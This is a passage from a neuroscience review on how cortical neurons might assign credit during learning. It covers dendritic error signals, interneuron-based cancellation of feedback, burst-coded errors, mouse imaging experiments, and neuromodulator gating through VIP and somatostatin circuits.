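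A neuron can't fire half a spike, so on a single trial actual and predicted firing never match exactly. These mismatches average out over many trials, but they also let the rule learn from reward. If a broadcast reward scales the learning rate, the rule reinforces the chance spikes that led to reward. Without teaching input, this reward-scaled rule is mathematically equivalent to an earlier rule for reinforcement learning.

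Urbanczik and Senn stored four activity patterns in a simulated network of 500 of these neurons by driving the right cell bodies at the right times. After 500 simulated seconds, brief stimulation brought back a whole pattern, which the network then sustained. But the experimenters had to know which neurons belonged to which pattern and give them a teaching signal directly, and a neuron several layers below the output receives no such signal.

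The biological evidence for the rule is also indirect. von Hünerbein and colleagues cite recordings from freely moving animals in which dendrites spiked several times as often as cell bodies, so activity in the two compartments can differ. Nobody has measured whether the dendrite's voltage comes to predict the cell body's, or whether its synapses follow this rule. The review also describes an objection from Aceituno and colleagues that it is unclear how a neuron would compute the difference between its compartments and deliver the result to the right synapse. Their alternative uses the change in a neuron's activity over time, but it learns slowly.

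### Subtracting the expected feedback

The layer above could act as the teacher for a neuron deep in the network, but its feedback reflects everything its neurons do, and most of that isn't an error. Sacramento, Bengio and colleagues (2018), in *Dendritic cortical microcircuits approximate the backpropagation algorithm*, proposed that inhibitory interneurons, probably somatostatin cells, cancel the part of the feedback that the network's own activity explains. Their pyramidal neuron has a basal dendrite, an apical dendrite and a cell body. The apical voltage is

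v_A = W_fb r_above − W_inh r_int,

where r_above is the activity of the layer above, r_int that of the interneurons, and W_fb and W_inh the weights through which each reaches the apical dendrite. Learning works in four steps:

1. The interneurons receive input from the pyramidal neurons of their own layer, plus a weak teaching input from the layer above, and come to reproduce the upper layer's activity. Their inhibitory synapses adjust until the apical dendrites are silent.
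2. A teaching input pushes the output neurons part of the way towards their targets. Their activity is now the old prediction plus some error.
3. This activity reaches the apical dendrites of the layer below. The interneurons subtract the prediction, and only the error remains.
4. The apical voltage shifts the cell body away from what the basal dendrite alone would produce, and the basal synapses change by the rule of Urbanczik and Senn.

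After its first backpropagation step, the two-neuron network has weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Its output is 0.2, the target is 1, and the backpropagated errors are −0.8 and +0.8. If the teaching input moves the output a fifth of the way to the target, to 0.36, the two apical dendrites receive +0.36 and −0.36 through feedback weights of +1 and −1. The interneurons still reflect an output of 0.2, so they remove +0.2 and −0.2. This leaves +0.16 and −0.16, a fifth of each backpropagated error with its sign reversed, as a weight change requires.

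#### Exact cancellation

This scheme is sensitive to small mistakes in the subtraction. If the interneurons cancelled only 90% of the expected feedback in the two-neuron network, the first neuron's apical voltage at output y would be

y + 0.2(1 − y) − 0.9y = 0.2 − 0.1y.

This is zero at y = 2, so learning would drive the output to twice the target. With 80% cancellation, the apical voltage would be 0.2 at any output, and learning would never stop. In the full model, plasticity at the inhibitory synapses keeps correcting such mismatches, though Sacramento and colleagues had to tune some learning rates so that the interneurons could keep up with changes in the other weights.

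Excitation and inhibition rise and fall together in the cortex, even within dendrites. The match might only have to hold between populations of cells, which would be less demanding than the model's pairing of each interneuron with one neuron in the layer above. But interneurons combine inputs from different cells nonlinearly, and von Hünerbein and colleagues consider a match this tight hard to reconcile with the biology.

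#### Matched weights and depth

Sacramento and colleagues show that the weight changes in their model equal those of backpropagation, up to a constant factor, when the feedback weights mirror the forward weights and the feedback is very weak. If λ is the strength of feedback relative to forward input, the error reaches layer k of an N-layer network multiplied by λ^(N−k+1). With λ = 0.2, the output layer gets 20% of the error, the layer below it 4%, and the next one 0.8%. A smaller λ improves the approximation but weakens the signal in the lower layers, so noise can more easily swamp it.

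No known mechanism lets one synapse copy the strength of another, so mirrored weights are a problem for every model of this type. In most of their simulations, Sacramento and colleagues used fixed random feedback weights and relied on feedback alignment. Feedback alignment alone works poorly in deeper networks and on harder tasks. Other proposals train the feedback weights, for example by using noise in the neurons' activity to estimate the strength of distant connections. Some evidence suggests that the feedback weights mainly need the right signs.

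With two hidden layers of 500 neurons each, the model misclassified 1.96% of handwritten digits, against 1.53% for a comparable network trained with backpropagation. To check that error signals reached the lower hidden layer, Sacramento and colleagues froze the weights between the two hidden layers, and the error rate rose only to 2.11%. In these simulations, they replaced the continuous voltages with a two-step calculation and started from weights at which the interneurons already cancelled the feedback. Classifying digits is also an easy task. Von Hünerbein and colleagues think it remains unclear whether the scheme can carry useful errors across more than two areas.

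Timing is another obstacle. A neuron's voltage u lags behind its input I, so in a deep network the error reaches a synapse after the activity that caused it has passed, unless the network's input stays constant while the network settles. One proposed solution, latent equilibrium, makes a neuron's output depend on u + τ du/dt instead of u, where τ is the membrane time constant. If the membrane follows τ du/dt = I − u, this sum equals I, which removes the lag. It also removes any trace of earlier input from the output, so later versions use two different time constants to restore some memory.

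Other models drop the subtraction in the dendrite and use separate pyramidal neurons to carry errors from area to area. These models need only loose matching between cell populations, and in simulation they have carried errors across several areas. Experiments have not yet confirmed that explicit error signals travel across several cortical areas, and early results from an ongoing study suggest that they do so only partially. Deep feedback control avoids passing errors layer by layer by sending the output mismatch to all areas at once.

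### Sending the error as bursts

In Sacramento's model, a neuron sends a single firing rate in which activity and error are mixed, and the interneurons must separate them again. Payeur, Guerguiev and colleagues (2020), in *Burst-dependent synaptic plasticity can coordinate learning in hierarchical circuits*, kept the two apart in the spike train itself. They count as an event either a single spike or a burst, which is two or more spikes within about 20 milliseconds of each other. Input near the cell body sets the rate of events, and feedback on the apical dendrite sets the probability that an event becomes a burst. The learning rule is

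dw/dt = η [B − P̄E] x̃,

where B is the neuron's burst rate, E its event rate and x̃ an eligibility trace of the sending neuron's activity. P̄ is the fraction of events that have been bursts over roughly the last one to ten seconds.

Suppose a neuron produces 10 events per second, and 20% of them are usually bursts. If feedback raises that share to 30%, the bracket is 3 − 0.2 × 10 = +1, and the active synapses strengthen. If feedback lowers it to 10%, the bracket is −1, and they weaken. At 20 events per second, the values are +2 and −2. So feedback sets the direction of the change, and the neuron's event rate affects only its size. The simulations confirmed this, and also showed that extra bursts in the *sending* neuron hardly affect the weight.

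For the error to travel further down, each receiving cell has to separate it from information about the input. Payeur and colleagues assumed that synapses near the cell body weaken briefly with each spike, so a burst has little more effect than a single spike. They assumed the opposite for synapses on the apical dendrite, which respond weakly to isolated spikes and strongly to rapid ones. Information about the input then moves up the hierarchy as the event rate, while the error moves down as bursts. In a simulation of two connected areas, the lower area's burst probability followed the upper area's burst rate, and the upper area's event rate followed the lower area's input.

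A single cell with 10 events per second produces only about two bursts per second, too few to estimate its burst probability quickly. Payeur and colleagues therefore averaged over 4,000 pyramidal neurons in each area, so the error in these simulations is meant for a group of cells rather than one neuron.

The spiking version learned only small tasks, such as responding when exactly one of two inputs is on. The version used for image classification replaced spikes with averaged rates and carried the two signals separately, with no synaptic filtering. Every neuron also produces some baseline bursts when there is no error, and these reach the apical dendrites below and look like errors there. The original model needs separate learning phases to measure and remove this baseline. A 2022 extension by Greedy and colleagues adds a second feedback connection that subtracts the baseline, much as Sacramento's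 interneurons do, and can learn continuously. A 2025 version by Stuck and colleagues uses long bursts for positive errors and short ones for negative errors. It learns more stably but has little experimental support. All the versions need feedback weights that resemble the forward ones.

Experiments have found that bursts triggered by the dendrite determine how its synapses change. In recordings that von Hünerbein and colleagues describe, the fraction of events that were bursts resembled an animal's detection errors. *Thalamocortical bursts encode reward contingencies and drive associative learning*, a 2026 study of mice, found neurons in the cortex, the thalamus and elsewhere whose bursts tracked whichever of two apertures, narrow or wide, currently predicted a reward. Their bursting could change with or without a change in ordinary firing, as the model requires. But the bursts reflected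 which aperture was rewarded, and the study does not show that they carried an error with a different sign for each neuron.

### One error for the whole neuron

These models give each neuron a single error, but a real neuron has dozens of branches, and a synapse far out on one of them affects the cell body less than a synapse close by. Safaai, Richards and Sabatini (2026), in *Shunting Inhibition and Dendritic Branching Shape Local Credit Assignment*, worked out what exact backpropagation would require inside a branching dendrite. For a synapse of strength g on branch n, the gradient is

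∂L/∂g = x Rₙ(E − Vₙ) · αₙδ,

where x is the presynaptic activity, Rₙ the branch's electrical resistance, Vₙ its voltage and E the voltage towards which the synapse pulls it. All of these are available at the synapse. The error δ at the cell body is not, and neither is αₙ, the fraction of a small voltage change on branch n that survives the journey to the cell body. If each of two branch points on the way passes on half, αₙ is 0.25.

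Safaai and colleagues then trained networks without the αₙ. When every branch of a neuron received that neuron's own error, a simple three-factor rule came close to backpropagation. When one broadcast number replaced the individual errors in some places, accuracy on three image tests stayed 5 to 6 percentage points below backpropagation, even with a more elaborate learning rule. In these networks, giving each neuron its own error mattered much more than giving each branch its own. The result doesn't explain how a neuron's error reaches the cell body.

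### Looking for the error in a living dendrite

Testing whether cortical dendrites carry such errors requires knowing what each neuron contributes to a task. In the mouse experiment with the rotating pattern, Francioni and colleagues set those contributions themselves. They picked layer 5 neurons with clean signals and randomly assigned each one to turn the pattern either towards the target or away from it. The mouse had 28 seconds to bring the pattern to the target for a drop of sugar water, and the researchers set the difficulty so that untrained activity would succeed about half the time. The study appeared in *Nature* on 25 February 2026, according to their department, MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. The figures below come from the January 2025 preprint and may differ slightly from the published ones.

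#### Measuring the dendrite against the cell body

The microscope switched between two depths, recording each about 15 times a second. One was the lower part of the apical trunk, which stood in for the cell body, and the other was the upper part, just below the tuft. Calcium signals at the two depths nearly always occurred together, but their relative size varied a lot. For each neuron, the researchers fitted a straight line giving the usual dendritic signal for each size of cell-body signal. An event's somato-dendritic residual is how far its dendritic signal lies above or below this line. If the line gives 2 and the dendritic signal is 2.5, the residual is +0.5, and the dendrite has amplified the event. Because of how the line is fitted, the residual has no linear relation to the size of the cell-body signal.

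Two checks suggest that the residual reflects input to the tuft. Anaesthesia, which reduces feedback to the cortex, lowered the average from 0 to −0.52. In other mice, the researchers used light to activate NDNF cells, layer 1 interneurons that inhibit the tuft, and the average dropped to −0.87.

The residual was also partly predictable. In some neurons, a linear classifier could predict whether the dendrite would amplify or attenuate the next event from the activity of the surrounding neurons in the previous two seconds. In the 82 of 466 neurons where the classifier's confidence tracked the size of the residual, it was 61% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

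A second classifier used the residuals of all recorded neurons to tell rewarded trials from unrewarded ones. The table compares results under normal conditions with results when the layer 1 interneurons were activated throughout the task. Results for shuffled data are in brackets.

| Measure | Normal | Layer 1 interneurons active |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome decoded from the 2 seconds after the trial's result | 63% (52%) | 48% (51%) |
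| Outcome decoded from the 2 seconds before it | 57% (49%) | 54% (50%) |
| Trials in which the mouse reached the target, days 1–8 | 63% | 51% |
| Trials in which the mouse reached the target, days 9–14 | 80% | 56% |

Chance level in the last two rows is 50%, so the mice with active interneurons never did significantly better than chance.

#### How strong the evidence is

The main result is that the two groups had opposite dendritic signals, but the differences were small. While the error was falling, the average residual was 0.005 standard deviations in neurons that turned the pattern towards the target and −0.14 in those that turned it away. While the error was rising, the values were −0.10 and +0.05. The gap between the groups, about 0.15 standard deviations, is highly statistically significant. With the layer 1 interneurons active, the groups did not differ significantly.

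The decoding accuracies of 63% and 57% are also modest. The residuals contain some information about success, but far too little to identify the outcome of a single trial. The effect of the interneurons on the signal before the outcome is also uncertain. Accuracy fell only from 57% to 54%, and the 54% comes from fewer sessions, so the loss of statistical significance doesn't show that the signal had gone.

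It is harder to tell whether the dendritic signal guides learning in the neuron or simply makes it fire. Strong dendritic input to a neuron that turns the pattern towards the target makes the neuron fire more, which reduces the error. Dendritic activity would then accompany falling error even without an error signal. The opposite signals persisted among neurons whose cell bodies were equally active while the error rose and while it fell, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. The signals also appeared in neurons that had no influence on the pattern but whose activity correlated with one of the two groups. A teaching signal that spreads to similar neurons would produce this, but so would shared input that drives them. Francioni and colleagues leave open how far the signals reflect moment-to-moment computation rather than instructions for changing synapses.

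The recorded signal also differs from the one backpropagation would deliver, because it followed the change in the error rather than the error itself. Suppose the pattern is at 30 degrees and the target at 90. Backpropagation would call for more activity in the helpful neurons whichever way the pattern was turning, because it is still 60 degrees short. The recorded signal changed sign with the direction of turning. Sacramento's model doesn't predict this. The burst rule responds to changes, since it compares bursting with the recent average, but in that model the feedback arriving at the dendrite would still be the error. Francioni and colleagues think their data could also fit target propagation, in which feedback gives each neuron a target activity instead of an error. The change in the error also resembles the temporal-difference signal attributed to dopamine, which is positive when the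 situation improves. A broadcast version of that signal would have the same sign in both groups of neurons, so something else would have to reverse it in one of them.

Activating the layer 1 interneurons prevented learning, but it also reduced calcium events, both in the dendrite and near the cell body, where they fell almost fivefold. The researchers allowed for part of this by recalibrating the task with the light on, so that the mice could reach the target with less activity. But the drop in calcium could itself have prevented learning, because in the plasticity model of *Burst control* less calcium can leave synapses unchanged or weaken them, whatever information the dendrite carries. The experiment therefore shows that learning this task requires normal activity in the layer 5 neurons and their dendrites, but not that it requires the *opposite* signals. Reversing the dendritic signal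 in one group of neurons and leaving the other alone would be a more direct test.

#### A related recording in frontal cortex

Scheib and colleagues recorded from a different area during a more natural kind of learning. A sound cued mice to lick a port on the left or right. Once the mice were expert, the researchers moved both ports to the right, so that the old movement to the right now hit the left port. The mice made this mistake on 42% of right-cued trials, up from 6%, and learned a new tongue movement over several days. On alternate days, the researchers imaged tuft dendrites and cell bodies of layer 5 neurons in the part of frontal cortex that prepares licking movements.

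Before the ports moved, cell bodies responded to both the go signal and licking, whereas the tufts responded mainly to the go signal. After the ports moved, some tuft activity appeared only when a mouse made a corrective movement after a mistake. An error signal in the strict sense should appear after every mistake, whether or not the mouse corrects it. These results support the idea that the tuft carries information the cell body doesn't, but here that information was about the correction.

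The study could not test whether each neuron receives its own error. Nobody knows how much any of these neurons contributes to a lick, and because the researchers recorded the dendrites and cell bodies on different days, they could not compute a residual for each cell. The feedback connections in frontal cortex also differ from those in sensory cortex, so frontal tufts may have a different function from the tufts that Francioni and colleagues recorded.

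#### Where the signal comes from

Francioni and colleagues name three possible sources for the error signal. The models of Sacramento and Payeur both need one of these, feedback from higher cortical areas, and Sacramento's also needs another, local inhibition. In the mouse task, the experimenters assigned the neurons' roles at random, so no feedback connection could have matched them in advance, and the brain would have to discover which neurons turn the pattern in which direction. The preprint does not establish whether each area computes its own error or receives one from the area above. Dopamine is a serious candidate for part of the signal, because earlier experiments in rodents and people showed that it contributes to learning to control a device with brain activity.

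## How neuromodulators and dendritic signals interact in real circuits

Etter proposes that global neuromodulatory signals and local dendritic signals meet in the apical dendrite, and that learning there needs both. Experiments support several links in the proposed circuit, but mostly one at a time, and the evidence is weakest for what happens inside the dendrite.

### The disinhibitory pathway

Etter's circuit works by disinhibition, in which one inhibitory cell silences another. A neuromodulator, often acetylcholine, excites VIP cells, which silence the somatostatin cells that inhibit the apical dendrite. The dendrite can then produce the calcium events that change its synapses.

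In this account, weak sensory input to the basal dendrites does not make the neuron fire. Adding feedback at the apical dendrite is still not enough for learning, because somatostatin cells block the calcium signal until a neuromodulator arrives. A complete test would switch the feedback and the neuromodulator on and off independently in the same neurons and measure the synapses under all four combinations. The main experiments each cover part of this design.

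The best-established link runs from VIP cells to somatostatin cells. In *Cortical interneurons that specialize in disinhibitory control*, Pi, Hangya and colleagues (2013) used light to activate VIP cells in awake mice while recording from single neurons nearby. The VIP cells briefly suppressed mainly somatostatin cells, along with some parvalbumin cells, which inhibit pyramidal neurons at the cell body. When mice performed a sound-discrimination task, both reward and punishment strongly activated VIP cells in auditory cortex. VIP activity also increased the gain of some excitatory neurons, so they responded more steeply to their input.

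Other work connects the circuit to lasting change. *A cortical disinhibitory circuit for enhancing adult plasticity* (2015) studied how quickly the visual cortex of adult mice raises its responses after a change in what the animals see. Activating the VIP–somatostatin circuit with light was enough to speed this up, and blocking it genetically prevented the improvement. The remaining link is the calcium spike in the dendrite, which *Cell-type-specific nicotinic input disinhibits mouse barrel cortex during active sensing* includes in its account of the whole chain, but as a hypothesis for later experiments.

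### Foot shocks and acetylcholine

*A disinhibitory microcircuit for associative fear learning in the auditory cortex* (Letzkus, Wolff and colleagues, 2011) provides the strongest evidence that a neuromodulator opens such a circuit during learning. Mice heard trains of rising or falling tones, and one of the two sounds came with a mild foot shock. A day later, the mice froze when they heard that sound, but those whose auditory cortex had been silenced during training froze much less.

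In anaesthetised mice, foot shocks strongly activated inhibitory cells in layer 1 and barely affected the neurons just below. The layer 1 response came in two waves. The first began 10 to 20 milliseconds after the shock and depended on glutamate, the cortex's main excitatory transmitter. The second began after 40 to 50 milliseconds, contained most of the spikes, and disappeared when the researchers blocked nicotinic receptors, one of the two classes of acetylcholine receptor. Stimulating the basal forebrain, which supplies most of the cortex's acetylcholine, excited the same cells without any shock. Acetylcholine acted within 50 milliseconds, faster than neuromodulators are usually thought to act.

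The layer 1 cells in turn inhibited parvalbumin cells. During the shock, 15 of 17 parvalbumin cells fired less, with an average drop of 42%, so pyramidal neurons lost much of their inhibition. Blocking nicotinic receptors reduced the average drop in firing to 11%. A tone paired with a shock produced about three times the calcium signal of the tone alone, while a shock alone produced almost none. This is close to the design with four combinations, although the second input was a sound rather than feedback to the apical dendrite.

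Two further experiments showed that the mice needed this loss of inhibition to learn. Blocking nicotinic receptors in auditory cortex before training reduced freezing the next day. Using light to activate parvalbumin cells during each shock and for five seconds afterwards restored the missing inhibition and also reduced freezing. The same mice learned normally when trained again without the light.

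The disinhibition in this study ran through parvalbumin cells and acted near the cell body, unlike in Etter's circuit, though the study is often cited for the VIP pathway. Letzkus and colleagues could not rule out that distant dendrites received as much inhibition as before, or even more. They describe disinhibition as allowing strong activity and plasticity, while the sound present at that moment selects which neurons change. The experiment thus supports the idea that a neuromodulator enables learning for a limited time, but sensory input determined which neurons changed, and nothing in the study required an error signal in a dendrite.

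Fear learning can also increase inhibition of the apical dendrites. *Bimodal modulation of L1 interneuron activity in anterior cingulate cortex* followed two types of layer 1 cell in this part of frontal cortex before and after fear conditioning. About 80% of the cells responded to tones, and learning changed the responses of about 70% of these, increasing some and decreasing others. Increases were more likely in neurogliaform cells, which inhibit apical dendrites, so the net inhibition from these cells rose. The study compared tone responses before and after learning, so the dendrites could still have been free of inhibition during the shock. But the result is evidence against treating fear learning as a simple release of the dendrites from inhibition.

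### One VIP signal for reward and punishment

Szadai, Pi and colleagues (2022), in *Cortex-wide response mode of VIP-expressing inhibitory neurons by reward and punishment*, tested whether VIP cells outside auditory cortex behave the same way. Mice learned to lick for water after one tone and to hold back after another, when licking brought a puff of air. The researchers recorded 811 VIP cells across the upper surface of the cortex in 16 mice. Of the 746 that responded to any event, 83% responded to the reward, 85% to the air puff and 73% to both. Cells that responded strongly to one tended to respond strongly to the other, with a correlation of 0.73.

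This similarity limits what neurons can learn from the VIP signal. Unlike a reward prediction error, VIP activity rises after both good and bad outcomes, so it can mark when something important happened but is a poor guide to whether it was good or bad. VIP cells are also scarce, making up only 1–2% of cortical neurons according to *Hearing in Complex Environments*, a review of auditory processing. If about 80% of cortical neurons are excitatory, there are 40 to 80 of them for each VIP cell, so VIP cells would have difficulty sending each excitatory neuron its own instruction.

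However, the broadcast varied across the cortex. VIP activity peaked about 0.06 seconds after the reward in auditory cortex but about 3 seconds after it in medial prefrontal cortex, where it also faded more slowly. Individual cells also differed, and the fastest type of response was common in parietal cortex and absent from primary visual cortex. Szadai and colleagues recorded the VIP cells but not the neuromodulators, so the differences could come from the neuromodulators, the cells' receptors or other inputs, such as the feedback VIP cells receive from other cortical areas.

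A test of attention shows more directly what VIP cells do not signal. In *Reward history guides focal attention in whisker somatosensory cortex*, Ramamurthy, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) trained mice to lick when any one of nine whiskers moved. They measured detection with d′, which is zero when an animal does no better than chance. After a trial with no touch, d′ was 1.13. It rose to 2.45 after several rewarded touches of the same whisker, and fell to 0.82 after several rewarded touches of a different one. Unrewarded touches did not improve detection.

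Pyramidal neurons in layers 2 and 3 showed the same pattern. Their responses to the recently rewarded whisker grew, mostly within the patch of cortex devoted to that whisker and the near half of the next patch. If VIP cells produced this boost by disinhibition, their responses should also have been specific to the whisker. Among 1,843 VIP cells in seven mice, responses to touch did grow after rewards, but by the same amount whichever whisker had earned them. Ramamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that a small subgroup of VIP cells could carry the specific signal. The attentional boost also faded after about ten seconds, so it may not follow the same rules as lasting synaptic change. Still, the result is evidence against VIP cells as the source of neuron-specific information. It leaves open the idea that they control when learning can happen, since that signal can be the same for every whisker.

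VIP and somatostatin cells also do not always change their activity in opposite directions. When a mouse runs in the dark, acetylcholine activates VIP cells in its visual cortex, as the proposed circuit requires. But when the mouse also sees a stimulus, running increases the visual responses of both VIP and somatostatin cells.

### Reversing the direction of change

Experiments in brain slices, where researchers can control exactly when two connected neurons fire, show that neuromodulators can affect both whether a synapse changes and whether it grows stronger or weaker. In 2007, Geun Hee Seol, Alfredo Kirkwood and colleagues paired the firing of neurons in slices of visual cortex. With a drug that mimics noradrenaline, the pairing only strengthened synapses, and with one that mimics acetylcholine at muscarinic receptors, it only weakened them.

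A neuromodulator can change a synapse even if it arrives after the neurons have fired. In 2015, Zuzanna Brzosko, Wolfram Schultz and Ole Paulsen made connected neurons in hippocampal slices fire in an order that normally weakens the synapse between them. When they added dopamine afterward, the synapse grew stronger instead, so it must have kept an eligibility trace of the earlier firing. The same year, Kaiwen He and colleagues reported that cortical synapses keep separate traces for strengthening and weakening, and that noradrenaline acts on the first and serotonin on the second. Because the researchers chose the chemical, dose and timing, these experiments show what synapses can do, but not which combinations occur in a learning animal.

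#### Climbing fibres and the cortex

Something similar happens in living mice, where an error signal sent to the cerebellum also affects plasticity in the cerebral cortex. Climbing fibres carry this signal from the brainstem to the main output cells of the cerebellar cortex. Silbaugh, Koster and Hansel (2025) studied their effect in *Cerebellar climbing fibers impact experience-dependent plasticity in the mouse primary somatosensory cortex*. Five minutes of air puffs to the whiskers, eight per second, increased the whisker responses of pyramidal neurons in layers 2 and 3 for at least an hour. When the researchers also activated climbing fibres with light once per second, the responses decreased instead.

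They then raised or lowered the activity of cortical inhibitory cells using engineered receptors that respond to a drug. They tested each of these four manipulations in three or four mice.

| Climbing fibres activated | Change to cortical cells | Whisker responses afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | Stronger |
| Yes | None | Weaker |
| No | Somatostatin cells more active | Weaker |
| Yes | Somatostatin cells less active | Stronger |
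| No | VIP cells less active | Weaker |
| Yes | VIP cells more active | Stronger |

These results fit the VIP–somatostatin part of Etter's pathway well. Raising somatostatin activity or lowering VIP activity had the same effect as the climbing fibres, and the opposite changes cancelled it. But the study measured responses in cell bodies, so it does not show what happened in the dendrites. Silbaugh and colleagues also point out that they measured how strongly neurons responded, not the strength of individual synapses. Reducing parvalbumin activity also restored the strengthening, so dendritic inhibition does not fully explain the effect.

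The signal reached the cortex through ordinary synapses, and the proposed route involves no neuromodulator. The route runs from the cerebellum to the zona incerta, a small region below the thalamus, whose cells inhibit a part of the thalamus that excites cortical VIP cells. When the researchers suppressed the zona incerta cells, climbing fibres no longer reduced the neurons' immediate responses to touch, but they did not test whether this also restored lasting strengthening. The VIP–somatostatin circuit therefore seems to be a control point that several systems can use, including one that carries errors. It is unknown whether climbing fibres use this circuit in ordinary learning, because the researchers activated many fibres together with light, in mice that had no task to learn.

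#### How a gate can change the sign

A gate that is only partly open could also produce the reversal, so the reversal does not prove that the signal was an instruction for each neuron to weaken its synapses. Suppose that, in the calcium-based plasticity model of *Burst control*, weakening begins at 1 unit of calcium and strengthening at 2. With little inhibition, three neighbouring dendrites reach 3, 1.5 and 0.5 units, so the first strengthens its synapses, the second weakens them and the third does not change. If somatostatin cells halve the calcium everywhere, the dendrites reach 1.5, 0.75 and 0.25 units. The first dendrite then weakens its synapses and the other two do not change.

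All three dendrites received the same unsigned broadcast, yet it reversed learning in one, stopped it in another and did not affect it in the third. Testing whether this happens in the cortex would require measuring calcium in the dendrites while changing the inhibition, which the climbing-fibre study did not do.

### Learning from a single dendritic event

The clearest example of a dendritic signal that controls lasting changes in synapses comes from the hippocampus, a brain structure central to memory. Many pyramidal neurons in its CA1 region are place cells, which fire when an animal is at a particular spot. A neuron can become a place cell after a single plateau potential, a long calcium event in its dendrites. In a process called behavioural timescale plasticity, the plateau potential changes synapses that were active within seconds of it, without the repeated joint firing that Hebb's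 rule requires.

Grienberger and Magee (2022), in *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations*, followed this process as mice learned where on a 180-centimetre treadmill belt they would receive sugar water. On the first day with a fixed reward location, the density of place cells near the reward more than doubled. The new place cells had the features expected from behavioural timescale plasticity. They appeared within a single lap, and their firing tended to shift to slightly before the position where they had first fired. The faster the mouse ran on that lap, the wider the stretch of belt they covered. A two-second plasticity window, for example, would cover 20 centimetres at 10 centimetres per second and 40 centimetres at twice that speed. Drugs that blocked either plateau potentials or the receptors needed for synaptic plasticity reduced the build-up of place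 cells near the reward.

Plateau potentials begin in the apical tuft, which receives input from layer 3 of the entorhinal cortex, the hippocampus's main gateway to the rest of the cortex. The researchers silenced only the entorhinal neurons that projected to their recording site, and only while the mouse was within 18 centimetres of the reward. The extra place cells near the reward appeared in six control mice but not in the eight mice whose entorhinal input was silenced. The silenced group still licked and ran normally, and the place cells that did form near the reward were as active as those of the controls. The entorhinal input was therefore *instructive* in the sense that it influenced which CA1 neurons changed and where on the belt they would fire.

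This signal differs from the errors in models of backpropagation. Recordings from 792 entorhinal axons showed that their activity varied greatly from lap to lap and that their preferred positions were spread evenly along the belt, with no crowding at the reward. Grienberger and Magee reproduced the extra place cells in a model in which a CA1 neuron had a plateau potential whenever enough of its entorhinal inputs happened to be active together. Mice slow down near the reward and spend about twice as long there, and this alone doubled the number of plateaus in the model. Adding the axons' sharper tuning near the reward brought the model close to the observed increase of about threefold. Neither the extra time nor the sharper tuning requires comparing an outcome with a target, so the signal can direct learning without being an error.

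The plateau need not come from the entorhinal cortex to be effective. *All-optical physiology resolves a synaptic basis for behavioral timescale plasticity* (Fan, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used light to activate individual CA1 neurons at chosen places in a virtual environment, and those neurons then responded stably to those places. The same process may work for other kinds of memory. *Rapid formation of non-spatial hippocampal representations consistent with behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity*, a 2026 study of mice using odours to solve a memory task, found that plateau-like events produced lasting responses to the odours. Inhibiting the medial entorhinal cortex made these events rarer, while inhibiting the lateral entorhinal cortex made them less likely to create a new response.

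The timing of reward signals is still hard to reconcile with a simple account in which the entorhinal cortex sends CA1 an instructive signal. *Rat hippocampal CA1 region represents learning-related action and reward events* found that CA1 responds to these actions and rewards sooner than the lateral entorhinal cortex does. The lateral entorhinal cortex is therefore unlikely to be the source of CA1's first response to a reward, although its input could still affect a later plateau potential.

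Neuromodulators are also involved in this build-up of place cells. In 2020, Alexandra Kaufman, Tristan Geiller and Attila Losonczy studied axons that reach CA1 from the locus coeruleus, the brain's main source of noradrenaline. The axons became active when the reward moved to a new place. Stimulating them near a familiar reward made place cells reorganise around it, and inhibiting them weakened the build-up around a moved reward. A neuromodulator and a dendritic input therefore both affect the same form of learning in CA1. But the two sets of experiments manipulated them separately, and do not show how noradrenaline acts. It might make plateaus more frequent, or make synapses respond more strongly to each one.

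### What the broadcast contributes

These results fit three accounts of what the neuromodulator adds. It could determine when synapses are able to change, the direction or size of the change, or part of the message that differs from neuron to neuron. Veneto, Kepçe and colleagues (2026), in *Cell-Type-Specific Synaptic Scaling Mechanisms Differentially Contribute to Associative Learning*, write the first account as an equation,

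τ dw/dt = η r_pre (r_post − r₀),

where r_pre and r_post are the activities of the two connected groups of neurons, r₀ is the receiving group's activity before learning, and τ sets the speed. The third factor η is 1 while an unpleasant stimulus is present and 0 at all other times, so the sign of the change depends only on the neurons' own activity. In their simulation of mice learning to avoid a taste, this rule also strengthened the response to a taste that had never come with the unpleasant stimulus. Slower adjustments, over hours, then made the memory specific. Turning learning on at the right moment was not enough to select the right synapses.

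η would take negative or graded values in the second account and differ between neurons in the third. Removing the neuromodulator during learning, while monitoring the dendrites, should have a different effect in each case.

| Role of the neuromodulator | Effect of removing it | Evidence that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Sets when synapses can change | Learning stops, but neighbouring dendrites still receive different signals | Nicotinic blockade prevents fear learning; VIP cells respond alike to reward and punishment |
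| Sets the direction or size of change | Learning slows or reverses across the whole population, but dendritic signals still differ | Drugs reverse plasticity in slices |
| Carries part of each neuron's own message | The differences between neighbouring dendrites shrink or disappear | VIP responses vary in timing between cells and areas, but nobody has linked this to individual neurons' errors |

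The evidence is strongest for the first account, at least in the cortex during fear learning. The slice experiments make the second plausible, and different neuromodulators could play different roles in the same tissue. The third has the least support. Ramamurthy and colleagues found no whisker-specific signal in the VIP population. As the calcium example shows, a uniform gate can affect neighbouring neurons differently, so different effects are not evidence that the neurons received different neuromodulatory signals.

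Recording the neuromodulator and the dendrites together would separate these possibilities. Fluorescent sensors can now measure acetylcholine, noradrenaline or dopamine around individual cells, and researchers could use one in the brain-controlled task of Francioni and colleagues, in which the experimenters decide whether each neuron helps or hinders. If the chemical rose equally around helpful and unhelpful neurons while their dendritic signals went in opposite directions, its concentration could not explain the difference. The neurons might still respond differently because they have different receptors, so the researchers would also have to block those receptors in a few scattered neurons. If those neurons kept their dendritic signals but their synapses stopped changing, the neuromodulator would be acting as a gate. If their dendritic signals lost their opposite signs, it would be part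 of the neuron-specific signal.

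## Learning rules that combine a broadcast with neuron-specific feedback

Experiments have mostly changed either the neuromodulator or the dendritic input. Models can combine both in a single weight change, which makes it easier to work out what each contributes. Neuroscientists would call the broadcast in these models global and the feedback local.

### A choice that marks its own synapses

*Control of synaptic plasticity in deep cortical networks* (Roelfsema and Holtmaat, 2018) reviews what makes synapses in sensory cortex change and suggests that neuromodulators and feedback connections act together. In this framework, when an animal chooses an action, the neurons that represent the choice send feedback to the sensory neurons that led to it. This feedback marks the synapses responsible for the choice. A neuromodulator such as dopamine then broadcasts whether the outcome was better or worse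 than expected, and the marked synapses strengthen or weaken accordingly.

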